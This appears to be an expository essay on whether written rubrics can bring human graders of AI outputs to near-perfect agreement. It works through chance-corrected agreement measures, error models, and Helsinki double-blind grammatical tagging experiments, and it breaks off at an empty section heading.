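# Whether rubrics can bring human graders of AI outputs to near-perfect agreement

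## The question and how agreement is measured

People who build and test large language models rely on human graders, who read what a model wrote, or the log of what it did, and give it labels such as safe or unsafe, right or wrong, and better or worse than another answer. Most graders work from a rubric, a written set of criteria with instructions for applying them, and answer each criterion as a separate question. Many of these labels have no answer key, so developers give the same sample to two or more people and count how often their labels match.

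Suppose a user writes that their chest has hurt since dinner and asks whether it can wait until morning. The model lists four possible causes, advises emergency care if the pain spreads to an arm or the jaw, and ends with the number of a nurse advice line. Two graders label the reply without seeing each other's labels, which the literature calls double-blind labelling (not in the medical sense). Both answer yes to the criterion "does it give a phone number?" The graders both understand the reply but disagree on "is it responsibly cautious?" One answers yes because the reply includes all the warning signs, and the other answers no because advice to someone with chest pain should begin with the emergency services.

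The phone-number criterion is structurally checkable, meaning that a grader can decide it by applying a written rule to the form of the text or the record of events, without judging quality, intent or harm. It is an open question whether rubrics made of such criteria can bring graders to near-ceiling agreement, which is about 99% identical labels or more than 0.9 on a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement.

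The hope that rubrics can bring graders to near-perfect agreement comes from linguistics. In *Specifying a shallow grammatical representation for parsing purposes*, Voutilainen and Järvinen (1995) labelled the same English texts independently and agreed on the morphology of 99.2% of words before any discussion. They credited a scheme built on structural distinctions and a manual that covered the common problem cases. An earlier summary of Helsinki work, *Three studies of grammar-based surface-syntactic parsing of unrestricted English text*, had predicted near-complete consensus "at least at a relatively low level of analysis". Physicians who grade chatbots' health answers disagree far more often than linguists who label morphology. A stronger version of the hope is that graders using a good rubric would disagree only on cases nobody could decide.

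### What disagreement costs

Safety evaluations usually report how often a model's replies break a policy. If the label depends on who grades the reply, an apparent difference between two models may be a difference between two graders. Human labels are also used to evaluate automated judges. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds, scores language-model judges by their agreement with human annotations. A judge cannot consistently agree with human annotators who disagree with each other.

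Developers train models on people's choices of the better of two answers, so disagreement among those people affects the model. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, point out that learning algorithms tolerate label errors scattered evenly over the data, but that hard items tend to cluster. A model trained on annotators' guesses in such a cluster can get easy items wrong.

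They also worked out how this affects a benchmark. If two annotators label 1,000 items and agree on 900, with both labels equally common, some of those matches are luck, as many as 125 at 95% confidence. Two systems that do equally well on the easy items could then differ by up to 35 answers, or 3.9% of the agreed set, by chance. That bound is cautious, and a normal approximation roughly halves it, but published rankings often depend on gaps of that size.

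High agreement does not guarantee a good rubric. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) stresses that high agreement shows that graders are consistent, and that oversimplified guidelines can also produce it. For example, two graders may agree perfectly that the chest-pain reply contains a phone number even though the number is wrong.

### Why two graders differ

Five causes account for most differences, and they call for different remedies.

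| Cause | In the chest-pain reply | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A grader skims past the last line and answers that there is no phone number | A second look |
| Gap in the manual | The reply says only "call 911", and no rule covers three-digit emergency numbers | A new rule |
| Missing information | The criterion asks whether the number works where the user lives, and the grader does not know the country | The missing fact |
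| Undecidable case | The reply says "you could see someone tomorrow", and nothing shows whether that is permission to wait or an additional suggestion | Nothing the graders have; the rubric can accept both labels |
| Difference of values | The graders weigh a missed heart attack against a needless night in hospital differently | A decision about whose standard applies |

The remedy in the last row is odd because it can make labels match without changing graders' minds. A company can write "emergency services first, always" into its rubric and get matching labels the next day from graders who still disagree about whether the rule is right.

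Voutilainen and Järvinen sorted their differences into just three categories: inattention, incomplete specification and undecidable analyses. Values affect the grading of AI outputs but hardly affect whether a word is a noun. The main distinction in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) is between noise that better instructions or corrected mistakes would remove and disagreement that comes from graders' beliefs and experience. Graders of preference data also often don't know what the user wanted. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces many split votes to prompts so open-ended that each answer fit a different valid reading.

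It is not always clear whether a disagreement comes from missing information or different values. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), a study of the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 models, annotators disagreed on about 8% of one model's outputs before they had written guidelines and about 3% afterwards. This suggests that the guidelines supplied missing information, though practice may also have helped. One output explained that a man called Tanaka had never visited Lebanon because he was too busy with his job as a ninja. An annotator with an East Asian background flagged it as harmful, but a North African annotator did not. The second annotator may not have recognised the stereotype (missing information), or may have recognised it and thought it harmless (values). The labels would be the same in either case. Only conversation between the annotators revealed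 this kind of difference.

Slips can be tested for most cleanly, because a slip is a label that its own author would correct on a second look. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) ran that test on a language task. Four annotators judged whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for every label. At least a month later, each annotator reviewed all 1,933 label-and-reason pairs, including their own, with the names removed. Annotators upheld 88.57% of their own. Removing the rejected pairs raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, from 0.35 to 0.50, so a good part of the apparent difference of opinion was error, though a good part remained. The error count is probably too high, because the items came from a collection selected for disagreement and because the annotators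 could read each other's reasons in the second round, so some may have changed their minds rather than caught a mistake.

In the basic model of *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), a label is the true value plus an error with three parts: the difficulty of the item, the stable tendency of the annotator, and momentary noise. An annotator without medical knowledge shows a stable tendency if they always mark as false the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. An annotator who accepts on Monday that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and rejects it on Thursday, shows momentary noise. To separate the two, the same person has to label the same item twice. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) also separates systematic from random variation, across causes in the data, the task and the annotator. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) notes that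 it is hard to know from a single round of preference labels whether a disagreement reflects opinion, low confidence or careless work.

### Open in form, and open altogether

Chew and colleagues give "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" as an example of ambiguity. Grammatically, "that can talk" could describe either the bird or the cage. The ambiguity is structurally unresolvable, because the sentence's form alone doesn't settle it, but a grader who knows that cages can't talk can still decide which reading is right.

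A case is undecidable if it remains unresolved after the graders have used everything available to them. To separate such cases from resolvable ones, Voutilainen and Järvinen worked mainly from structure, used meaning and the surrounding text when structure wasn't enough, and accepted two analyses only when both seemed equally legitimate. For instance, in "free trade will mean you destroy more", "more" can be an adverb (destroy to a greater extent) or a pronoun (destroy more things), and both fit the sense of the passage.

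The stronger version of the hope, that only undecidable cases will remain in dispute, depends on the difference between "structurally unresolvable" and "undecidable". The form of a reply never settles whether it is responsibly cautious. If the two terms meant the same thing, every disagreement over caution would therefore count as undecidable, and the claim would be true by definition. To test it, someone has to check whether a closer reading, a rule or a fact would have settled each remaining disagreement. The outcome of a discussion between graders doesn't prove whether a case is undecidable, since a grader may hold out from stubbornness or simply give in.

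### Four measures of agreement

The agreement rate is the share of items that graders give the same label. It does not correct for chance, so two graders who both answer "safe" nearly every time will agree on nearly every item.

Cohen's kappa makes that allowance for two graders. Write A for the agreement rate and C for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

For a yes/no label, if one grader says yes to a share a of the items and the other to a share b, then C = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two graders. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be used with any number of graders, with missing labels, and with scales on which small disagreements should count for less than large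 ones. For two graders with plain categories and no missing labels, alpha nearly equals kappa when the graders use each label at the same rate as each other.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa and a different C. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, starts from the premise that lucky matches arise only when at least one rater is guessing, and that raters guess on only some items. A guess on a yes/no label produces a match half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the two labels, as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of yes answers. Half of that gives

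C = 2p(1 − p)

Suppose two graders each flag 20 of the same 1,000 model replies as violations, and they have 10 flags in common. They agree on 980 replies, the 10 they both flag and the 970 that neither flags, so A = 0.98. For kappa, C = 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, and κ = 0.0192 / 0.0392, or about 0.49. Alpha is also about 0.49. For AC1, C = 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392, and the coefficient is 0.9408 / 0.9608, or about 0.98. Both graders would report a 2% violation rate, but when one flags a reply, the other flags it only 50% of the time.

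Results like this are common where one label is rare:

- Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *VABench*, had three people label simulated robot runs steered by AI models. On whether the model had located its target, all three agreed in 97.41% of runs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.723 and AC1 was 0.982.
- In Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues (2026), *Exposía*, instructors graded student work on dozens of criteria. On one group of criteria a weighted agreement rate of 0.98 went with an alpha of −0.01.
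- *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 for two annotators who gave the same score 78.6% of the time and were never more than one point apart.

All three blame the skew in the labels and consider kappa misleading in such cases. They are partly right. When nearly all labels are the same, C is close to 1, so kappa's denominator is tiny and a few disagreements change the result a lot. But it goes too far to conclude that kappa is simply wrong in these cases.

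In Gwet's example, two raters classify 125 people as plus or minus. One rater gives 2 minuses and the other gives 5, never to the same person. They agree on 94.4% of people, but Scott's pi, a chance-corrected coefficient closely related to kappa, is −0.03. Gwet finds this counterintuitive, but if minus stands for "breaks the safety policy", a coefficient near zero fairly describes how well the raters identify violations. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes its own near-zero kappas to a few disagreements on rare violations, which are what the benchmark is designed to find.

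AC1 can err in the other direction. Suppose 1 reply in 100 breaks the policy, and one grader is perfect while the other marks everything safe without reading. They agree on 99% of replies, so AC1 is 0.99, but kappa is 0. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media, found a kappa of 0.000 in subsets where one annotator had used only the common label, and treated the high AC1 as the better measure. That may well be right for its data, but the coefficients don't show whether that annotator read carefully and found no exceptions or clicked through without reading.

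The two thresholds for near-ceiling agreement are therefore not interchangeable. A kappa of 0.9 requires 95% identical labels when the labels are evenly split, but 99.6% when 2% of items are flagged. James notes that the usual verbal grades for kappa, from "poor" to "almost perfect", are not universally accepted. When violations are rare, the most useful figure to add is the agreement on flagged items, which was 50% in the worked example.

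### The arithmetic of 99%

Assume that the rubric has no gaps left and that the graders have every fact they need. Two quantities then limit agreement on a yes/no label. Let u be the share of items that are undecidable, on which each grader tosses a fair coin. Let s be the rate at which each grader slips on the rest, independently of the other. On a decidable item the graders match if both are right, with probability (1 − s)², or if both slip, with probability s², because only one wrong label exists. Those add up to 1 − 2s + 2s². On an undecidable item they match half the time. So:

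agreement = (1 − u)(1 − 2s + 2s²) + u/2

| Slip rate s | u = 0 | u = 1% | u = 2% | u = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| 0.25% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| 0.5% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| 1% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| 2% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.2% | 93.8% |

Graders who never make mistakes can reach 99% agreement with up to 2% of items undecidable. If every item is decidable, each grader can get about one label in 200 wrong and still reach 99%. If 1% of items are undecidable, each can get only about one in 400 wrong.

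The claim that disagreement remains only on undecidable cases amounts to s = 0, which a 99% agreement rate cannot establish. Three cells in the table show 99% agreement, and slips cause all of the disagreement in one, about half in another and none in the third. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman built their model on s = 0, with perfect agreement on easy items and coin tosses on hard ones, but said it would need to include random errors on easy items when there are many annotators. In *VariErr NLI*, annotators failed to uphold about 11% of their own labels and reasons. Their task was much harder than looking for a phone number, so the figure is not an estimate of s for a checkable criterion, but it makes zero look like a strong assumption.

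The fair coin is also a simplification. If both graders independently answer "safe" on nine in ten undecidable items, they match on 82% of them, and overall agreement could reach 99% even with more than 5% of items undecidable. A consistent difference in values lowers agreement more than coin tossing does, since graders never match on items that one always calls "safe" and the other always calls "unsafe".

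The requirement is even stricter when a label is rare. Suppose 2% of replies are real violations, none are undecidable, and each grader slips on 0.5% of labels. The graders then agree on 99% of replies, but about a fifth of each grader's flags are slips on harmless replies. When one grader flags a reply, the other flags it only 80% of the time, and kappa is about 0.79. To raise kappa above 0.9, each grader would have to slip on no more than about one label in 500.

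### From one criterion to a whole reply

A rubric with ten criteria gives a pair of graders ten chances to differ on every reply. If they match on 99% of labels for each criterion, and their disagreements on different criteria are independent, they give identical labels on all ten for 0.99¹⁰ of replies, or about 90%. With 36 criteria, the number instructors used to grade student research proposals in Zyska and colleagues' study, this would fall to about 70%. To match on all ten criteria for 99% of replies, graders would need to match on 99.9% of labels for each criterion.

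Graders' differences on separate criteria are probably not independent. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found signs that annotators could not separate individual criteria from their overall view of an answer, and suggests that a first impression may influence each judgement. Two graders with opposite first impressions would then differ on several criteria of the same reply, and more of the other replies would match completely. If graders agree 99% of the time on each of ten criteria, the share of replies on which they match completely can range from 90%, when no two differences fall on the same reply, to 99%, when all the differences fall on the same few. Independent differences would give a figure close to the bottom of that range.

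An average over criteria also doesn't show which criteria graders disagree on. Zhang and colleagues report agreement for each of their nine criteria. All three annotators agreed on whether the model used the robot's commands sensibly in 99.88% of runs, and on whether it analysed the fine details before making contact in 87.38%. The average over all labels was 95.69%. If disagreements on the nine criteria were independent, all three annotators would agree on every criterion in only about two thirds of the runs to which all nine apply.

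## Double-blind labelling of grammar in Helsinki, 1995 to 2011

Computational linguists label each word of a text with a tag that gives its word class and inflection, such as plural noun or past-tense verb. A program that assigns these tags is called a tagger. Developers measure a tagger's accuracy by comparing its output with an answer key written by linguists, so they need to know how consistently linguists can tag a text.

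In 1992 Kenneth Church, who had built a tagger at AT&T Bell Laboratories, argued that linguists who tag a text independently still disagree about several percent of the words after discussing their differences. Later papers give different figures for his claim. *Comparing a Linguistic and a Stochastic Tagger*, by Samuelsson and Voutilainen, puts the disagreement at 3% of words or more, and *A Double-Blind Experiment On Interannotator Agreement*, by Voutilainen and Purtonen, puts it at 5%. According to *Definitional, personal, and mechanical constraints on part of speech annotation performance*, by Babarczy, Carroll and Sampson (2006), Church knew of agreement rates between 95% and 99% and thought the lower figure more realistic. If he was right, nobody could meaningfully report a tagger accuracy above about 97%. This mattered to the Helsinki group because they reported that their own system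 kept the correct analysis for 99.7% of words.

Elizabeth Eyes and Geoffrey Leech were more hopeful, as were Marcus, Marcinkiewicz and Santorini in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*. Both groups thought that careful experts could agree on nearly every word, though Voutilainen and Järvinen complained that they offered very little evidence. In an experiment by Marcus and colleagues, four annotators with graduate training in linguistics differed on 7.2% of words when they tagged by hand and on 4.1% when they corrected a tagger's output. The rate for corrected output was 3.5% without one of the eight texts, which contained a symbol for chemical and other formulas whose word class the guidelines didn't give. Marcus and colleagues estimated an error rate well under 1% for texts that two people had corrected in turn and whose differences the team had then settled.

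*An experiment on the upper bound of interjudge agreement* (Voutilainen, 1999) cites Marcus and colleagues for disagreement on over 3% of words "even after negotiations", but Marcus and colleagues describe no negotiation. Their figures come from annotators working independently and include careless mistakes, so they provide little evidence about Church's claim, which concerned the disagreements that remain after discussion.

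### How the protocol worked

Voutilainen and Järvinen tested the claim on themselves. They used the tag set of English Constraint Grammar, the Helsinki system, whose 139 tags combine into about 180 different analyses. They followed the same steps for each text:

1. A program lists every possible analysis of each word. For "That round table might collapse" it gives five analyses of "that" and eight of "round".
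2. Each linguist works alone on a copy and marks the correct analysis of every word that has more than one. Both can consult the manual, and either can mark two analyses that seem equally legitimate.
3. Another program compares the copies and picks out the words on which they differ.
4. The linguists go through those words together and decide whether each difference came from a slip, a gap in the manual or an undecidable case.
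5. They write a consensus version, and add a rule to the manual for any construction it had failed to cover.

The texts came from a newspaper, a software manual and a science magazine, about 2,000 words from each. The linguists labelled them one after another, so they could see whether the new rules reduced later disagreement. After labelling word classes, they repeated the procedure for syntax, choosing from 30 tags for each word's role in its sentence, such as subject, object or auxiliary verb.

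The labellers allowed themselves to keep two analyses in the consensus version if they still disagreed, if the analyses amounted to the same thing, or if the sentence itself was ambiguous. The first case never arose.

### The 1995 results

On word class, the linguists' independent labels differed on about 50 of the 6,071 words. The great majority were slips. One linguist marked "that" as a pronoun in "That there was no outburst of protest over the new policy suggests...", where it is plainly a conjunction. In another slip, "attend" was marked as an infinitive in a clause about children "who attend her classes". The few other differences came from gaps in the manual. For example, one linguist called "one" a numeral in "one of the busiest times of the school year" and the other called it a pronoun. They decided that the distinction is meaningless before "of" and wrote that into the manual.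 Each of the three texts led to one new rule for word class, and only three words kept two analyses.

Syntax was harder, and the linguists' independent labels matched on 96.8% of words, which left nearly 200 to discuss. Most of these differences were obvious mistakes too, such as marking "was" as the main verb in "He was addressing his hosts". But the syntax manual had started with only twelve entries, and the linguists had to add seven, five of them after the first text. Initial disagreement fell from 4.2% of words in the first text to 3.0% in the second and 2.6% in the third. The new rules probably helped, though practice and the change of text may account for some of the fall.

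The rules did little to reduce disagreement about phrases that begin with a preposition. These phrases can modify either the noun before them or the whole clause, often with almost no difference in meaning. The linguists disagreed on 5.7% of prepositions in the first text and 4.5% in the last. They often settled these cases by accepting both analyses, and 32 words in all were left with two analyses.

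Other cases could not be resolved from sentence structure alone, so the linguists relied on the surrounding text. In one sentence, Germany wanted "the heads of European governments and perhaps Japan" to issue a declaration. Grammatically, this could mean that either Japan itself or the head of its government would join in. The linguists chose the second reading because it made better sense in context.

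### Agreement where there was a choice

The 99.2% agreement includes many words on which the linguists could hardly have disagreed, because the program offered more than one word-class analysis for only 41.0% of the words. If all the disagreements fell on those words, the linguists agreed on about 98.0% of them (1 − 0.8 / 41.0). For syntax, the program offered more than one analysis for 42.9% of the words, and the same calculation gives 92.5%.

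These lower figures are the ones to compare with a rubric, where every criterion offers a choice.

The linguists' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, depends on how often they used each tag, which Voutilainen and Järvinen do not report. Babarczy and colleagues consider kappa very difficult to apply to large tag sets, because nobody can estimate reliably how often a person uses a rare tag. But rare tags add almost nothing to the agreement expected by chance, so kappa can still be roughly bounded. With 98.0% agreement, it exceeds 0.9 if the agreement expected by chance is below 80%. Chance agreement could reach 80% only if a single tag covered nearly nine in ten of the ambiguous words, which is hard to imagine in a scheme with 180 analyses. For syntax, chance agreement would have to be below about 25%. It would be if no single role accounted for more than a quarter of the choices,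 which is likely but less safe to assume.

Before they discussed anything, the two linguists agreed almost perfectly on word class by a chance-corrected measure, even if one counts only real choices. They gave identical labels for slightly under 99% of those choices.

### Rules, and distinctions left out

Voutilainen and Järvinen sorted the entries in their syntax manual into three types. The first type chooses between plausible analyses. For example, a number between commas after a name, as an age often appears in a newspaper, is always a postmodifier and never an apposition. The second type drops a distinction in a particular context. An "-ing" form before a noun is always an adjective, so nobody has to decide whether it is a noun. The third type adopts a policy that many grammarians would reject. In sentences with a formal subject, such as "there" in "there is a problem", they classed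 "a problem" as a subject complement, although grammarians usually regard it as the real subject.

Each of these rules is a convention for getting two people to give the same answer where a competent linguist could defend another. For example, the linguists at first disagreed about the phrase "managers' keeping in touch with employees". One could reasonably describe "managers'" as the subject of "keeping", but the Helsinki scheme does not recognise subjects in clauses of that kind, so the linguists settled the case by following the scheme.

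Even without the manual, the tag set prevented many disputes. It did not distinguish between verb, noun and adjective uses of "-ing" forms, or between abbreviations, proper nouns and common nouns. It also ignored the difference between noun and adjective for words whose two uses mean much the same. *A syntax-based part-of-speech analyser* (Voutilainen, 1995) describes the same policy for the syntax of a related parser, which leaves out certain distinctions that structure cannot resolve. Samuelsson and Voutilainen name the manual and the avoidance of vague semantic distinctions as the two main reasons for the high agreement.

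In the American project, Marcus and colleagues kept the distinctions among adjectives, nouns and participles, and let annotators give a word two tags when they could not decide. Any combination was possible, but annotators used only five pairs: adjective or noun, adjective or present participle, adjective or past participle, noun or gerund, and adverb or particle. The Helsinki tag set avoided many of the distinctions in the first four pairs, so the Helsinki linguists seldom had to make the choices that left the American annotators unsure.

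A tagging scheme can sometimes drop a distinction without losing information. Marcus and colleagues gave prepositions and subordinating conjunctions a single tag because they can be told apart later by checking whether a noun phrase or a clause follows. Whether "training" in a given sentence is more of a noun or more of a verb can't be recovered that way, so a scheme that reaches high agreement by dropping this distinction doesn't help a project that needs it.

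Critics suspected that the Helsinki scheme had become too easy to be interesting. Samuelsson and Voutilainen responded by training a statistical tagger on 357,000 words labelled with Helsinki tags. It mislabelled 3.5% of words in similar text and about 4.7% in new text, no better than such taggers did with better-known tag sets. The scheme was therefore still hard for a program of the time. This only partly answers the critics, because what is hard for a program may be easy for a person. An attentive linguist can tell the infinitive "attend" from the present tense at once, but a tagger that uses two or three neighbouring words may not. The scheme may well have dropped most of the distinctions that people disagree about while keeping most of those that programs get wrong.

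In *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?* (2014), Plank, Hovy and Søgaard deliberately gave annotators no guidelines for hard cases. The annotators, who had degrees in linguistics, tagged newspaper text, tweets and transcribed speech with only twelve word classes. They confused the same pairs of classes in all three kinds of text, which random slips would not produce. Three linguists with doctorates then judged whether each tag in 440 pairs of competing tags from newspaper text was plausible in context, and found that only about 20% of the conflicts were errors. When nine linguistics faculty members received ten of the examples, they disagreed on eight.

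Most disagreements in Plank and colleagues' study were thus over debatable cases, while most in Helsinki came from carelessness. The manual probably explains much of the difference. One debatable case was the word "his" in "his car", which some grammars call a determiner and others a pronoun. This is a gap in the manual rather than an undecidable case, because one added line would settle it. Plank and colleagues would rather not write that line, because models trained on the labels would inherit one school's theory. Their objection is sound if labels are supposed to reflect what linguists think, but it has less force if they only have to be consistent.

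### Two newcomers

In 1999 Voutilainen himself raised several doubts about the earlier experiment. Both judges had been very experienced, and one had helped to develop the tag set, whereas most large projects hire students. A tagger's developers may also come to label text as it does without noticing, and so repeat its mistakes in the answer key. The sample was small. The judges had also gone straight from comparing their labels to negotiating, so nobody could cleanly separate slips from differences of opinion.

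He therefore hired two people who had never used the scheme. One had just finished a master's degree in English philology and the other was an advanced undergraduate. They trained for about 30 hours on ten short extracts. After each extract, an expert went over the differences between the trainee's version and the expert's own, almost always pointing to the section of the documentation that decided the case. The trainees then tagged 55,724 words from four texts: an article on Japanese culture, one on patents, excerpts from Californian law and a medical text.

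The main innovation was a second round of blind labelling. Where the two versions differed, a program marked the word with "RECONSIDER" in both copies. It put the same mark on some other ambiguous words as decoys. Each linguist knew that the other had analysed some of the marked words differently, but not which ones. Without decoys, a linguist who trusted the other's judgement could have taken every mark as a correction and switched to the alternative instead of thinking about the word again. The two linguists met to discuss the remaining differences only after this round.

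The two labellers differed on 513 words in the first round and on 112 after reconsideration. When they looked at these 112 together, 85 turned out to be slips. They held firm and different opinions on 13 of the rest, and both were unsure about the other 14.

Agreement was therefore 99.08% at first, 99.80% after the blind second look, and 99.95% after discussion, counting the joint doubts as disagreements. Voutilainen gives only the 99.80% figure in the text, as the agreement before negotiations. That figure is correct for that stage, when 112 differences remained in 55,724 words, but Babarczy and colleagues, who studied disagreement under a more detailed English scheme, took it for a misprint of 99.08%. Readers who take it for the first-round figure will overestimate the newcomers' consistency.

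The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how often trained people slip on a task that is mostly structurally checkable. The program listed 1.84 analyses per word, almost the same as in 1995, so about 41% of the words, or some 22,800, probably offered a choice again. The two linguists resolved 486 differences as slips, or about 243 each, which is a little more than one per hundred choices. To agree on 99% of the choices at the first attempt, they could have made only about half as many slips. After the blind second look they agreed on about 99.5% of the choices, still without having discussed the text with each other.

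One of the two labellers admitted that much of the work was too routine to keep a person alert. The discussion was harder and took almost nine hours, or nearly five minutes for each of the 112 words. Voutilainen presumes that the uncertain and contested cases took much of that time. Ten of the 13 firm conflicts appear to come from the law text, which had no cases of joint doubt. A single recurring construction may have caused all ten, in which case one more rule might have prevented most of the conflicts in the experiment.

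### Finnish syntax

Voutilainen and Purtonen repeated the procedure with Finnish syntax in 2011, with a much larger task for each word. Two trained annotators had to say which other word it depends on and which of 15 functions it has. They had no program-generated list of candidates to choose from. The three texts, totalling 2,039 words in 176 sentences, came from the novel *Sophie's World*, online news and Wikipedia. As in 1999, a second blind round with decoys followed the first.

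The annotators agreed on both the dependency and the function of 89.7% of words at first, 94.7% after the blind second look and 98.9% after discussion. The 92.5% on English words that offered a choice is a fairer comparison for the first figure than the 96.8% for English syntax, because every Finnish word required a decision.

After the second round, the annotators assigned a cause to each remaining difference. A word they differed on in both respects appears in both columns.

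| Cause | Which word it depends on | Its function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 21 | 13 | 34 |
| Gap in the manual, settled in discussion | 13 | 22 | 35 |
| Gap in the manual, left for separate study | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| Real ambiguity | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Knock-on from another difference | 37 | 37 | 74 |
| Total | 92 | 90 | 182 |

The paper calls the largest group of differences, 41% of the total, domino effects. When two annotators choose different main words for a phrase, they have to attach its other words differently too, so one disagreement becomes three or four. This often happens in sentences with missing words, which are common in fiction. Of the other 108 differences, 61 came from gaps in the manual, 34 from slips and 13 from real ambiguity. The share of slips would be higher if the count included the differences that the blind second look had already removed.

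The annotators handled long sentences with several embedded clauses remarkably consistently, but kept differing on expressions of time and place. The reason lies in how the manual was made. *Designing a dependency representation and grammar definition corpus for Finnish* (Voutilainen, Lindén and Purtonen, 2011) describes how three linguists first analysed 19,000 example sentences from a descriptive grammar of Finnish, and the manual grew out of that work. Grammarians choose examples that interest them, so such a book has plenty on unusual types of clause but less on how to analyse dates, quantities and titles in front of names, which are common in ordinary text. The examples were also mostly isolated sentences, which gave little help with fragments that depend on the sentence before.

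A rubric for AI outputs could easily have the same problem if its developers write it around a collection of interesting failures. It would then be most detailed on rare cases and have gaps on common ones.

### Objections to the evidence

The three experiments give four sets of results:

| | English word class, 1995 | English syntax, 1995 | English word class, 1999 | Finnish syntax, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
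| Words | 6,071 | 6,071 | 55,724 | 2,039 |
| First independent labels | 99.2% | 96.8% | 99.08% | 89.7% |
| After a blind second look | no such round | no such round | 99.80% | 94.7% |
| After discussion | 100% | 100% | 99.95% | 98.9% |

The bottom row is the least reliable evidence about a rubric, because one of the two linguists may simply have given in during discussion. In 1995 the linguists went from their independent labels to 100% agreement by discussion alone. The blind second look leaves less to discussion. In 1999 it accounted for 401 of the 486 differences that the linguists resolved. For Finnish syntax it accounted for 100 of 186 words, and discussion accounted for the other 86.

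Blind reconsideration is itself biased towards agreement, because people look again mainly at words on which they differed. Errors that both made can survive unless those words happen to be marked as decoys. Neither paper gives the number of decoys. If there were few, a mark would strongly suggest a disagreement, and a linguist could work out the other's choice for any word with only two plausible analyses.

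The newcomers of 1999 showed that people other than the scheme's developers could apply it. But the same expert had corrected both of them for 30 hours, so they may have learned that expert's unwritten habits along with the manual. A stricter test would give the documentation to two people trained by different teachers. This hardly matters for a company that trains all its graders together, but it does matter for an outside group that wants to reproduce a benchmark's labels from the published rubric, because that group has no access to the teacher.

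Giving two people a list of possible analyses could also lead them to the same answer. Babarczy and colleagues tested this with a different tag set. At a medium level of detail, two analysts agreed on 98.0% of tags when both chose from a list, and on 97.8% in one text and 97.9% in another when one of them tagged by hand instead. The list evidently made little difference at that level, though it did help with finer distinctions.

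Later work on English largely answers the fair complaint that the 1995 experiment, and even more so the Finnish one, used too small a sample. Voutilainen had two experts tag another 38,202 words in 1995, and slightly over 99% of their analyses were identical at the first comparison. Samuelsson and Voutilainen did the same with about 55,000 words of journalism, science and manuals, and found 99.3% agreement. In a significance test, they calculated that if any two judges were bound to disagree on at least 3% of words, a sample of that size would show less than 2.88% disagreement only one time in twenty. Their judges differed on 0.7% of words before discussion and on 21 words after it.

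The test refutes the claim that disagreement on 3% of words is unavoidable, since one pair of judges who do better is a counterexample. It doesn't show how a typical pair would do, because the calculation treats the tens of thousands of words as the sample, and each experiment had just two judges. The result also applies only to the Helsinki tag set, so Church may still have been right about the tag sets he had in mind.

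Letting the labellers mark two answers had little effect on agreement. Counting every word with two accepted analyses in 1995 as a disagreement lowers the figures after discussion from 100% to 99.95% for word class and 99.5% for syntax.

### What remained in dispute

In all these experiments, most differences were either slips or gaps in the manual, and few were undecidable. In 1995, at most 3 of the roughly 50 initial differences over English word class could have been undecidable, and at most 32 of nearly 200 over syntax. In the 55,000-word sample that Samuelsson and Voutilainen used, 21 of about 385 initial differences persisted. In 1999, 27 of 513 persisted, counting both conflicts and joint doubts. These shares are about one in twenty, except in English syntax, where prepositions caused trouble.

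These counts miss undecidable words for which both linguists happened to choose the same analysis. If they chose at random between two options, they would have matched on half of the undecidable words, so the true number in 1999 might have been 54 rather than 27, which is still only about one word in a thousand.

Some of the results fit the stronger hope that discussion leaves only undecidable cases in dispute. Both judges agreed that the 21 words in the 55,000-word sample were genuinely ambiguous. The 13 conflicts of 1999 are less clear, because each linguist was sure of the answer and nobody reports trying to settle the matter with a new rule. The Finnish results go against this hope. After discussion, the annotators still had no common analysis for 23 words, and most of these probably belong to the constructions they had set aside for separate study, which they expected to settle with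 further work on the manual.

The procedure is also slow and expensive. When Voutilainen and colleagues built their collection of 19,000 Finnish sentences, they thought double-blind labelling with negotiation would probably give the most consistent labels, but they lacked the time and money for it. Instead, the three linguists labelled separate parts and checked each other's work.

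## Why experts still disagreed under a very detailed scheme

The Helsinki linguists reached high agreement partly by leaving out distinctions that people find hard to draw. Geoffrey Sampson, a linguist at the University of Sussex, instead designed his SUSANNE scheme for annotating English to mark every grammatical distinction that anyone can define precisely. It has 333 tags for words alone, and its manual is about 500 pages long. Two experts in the scheme still differed on about 3% of words, so even rules this detailed were not enough to make them agree completely.

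Babarczy and colleagues ran that experiment to find out whether agreement is limited more by definitions that don't give every word a single correct tag or by people's failure to apply definitions that do. They compare the problem to measuring clouds. A cloud has fuzzy edges, so beyond some level of precision it has no exact volume to measure. But if the instruments are too crude to get anywhere near that level, a sharper definition of the cloud's edge won't improve the measurements. They admit the analogy isn't perfect, because clouds exist independently of people and language doesn't.

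### Agreement at three levels of detail

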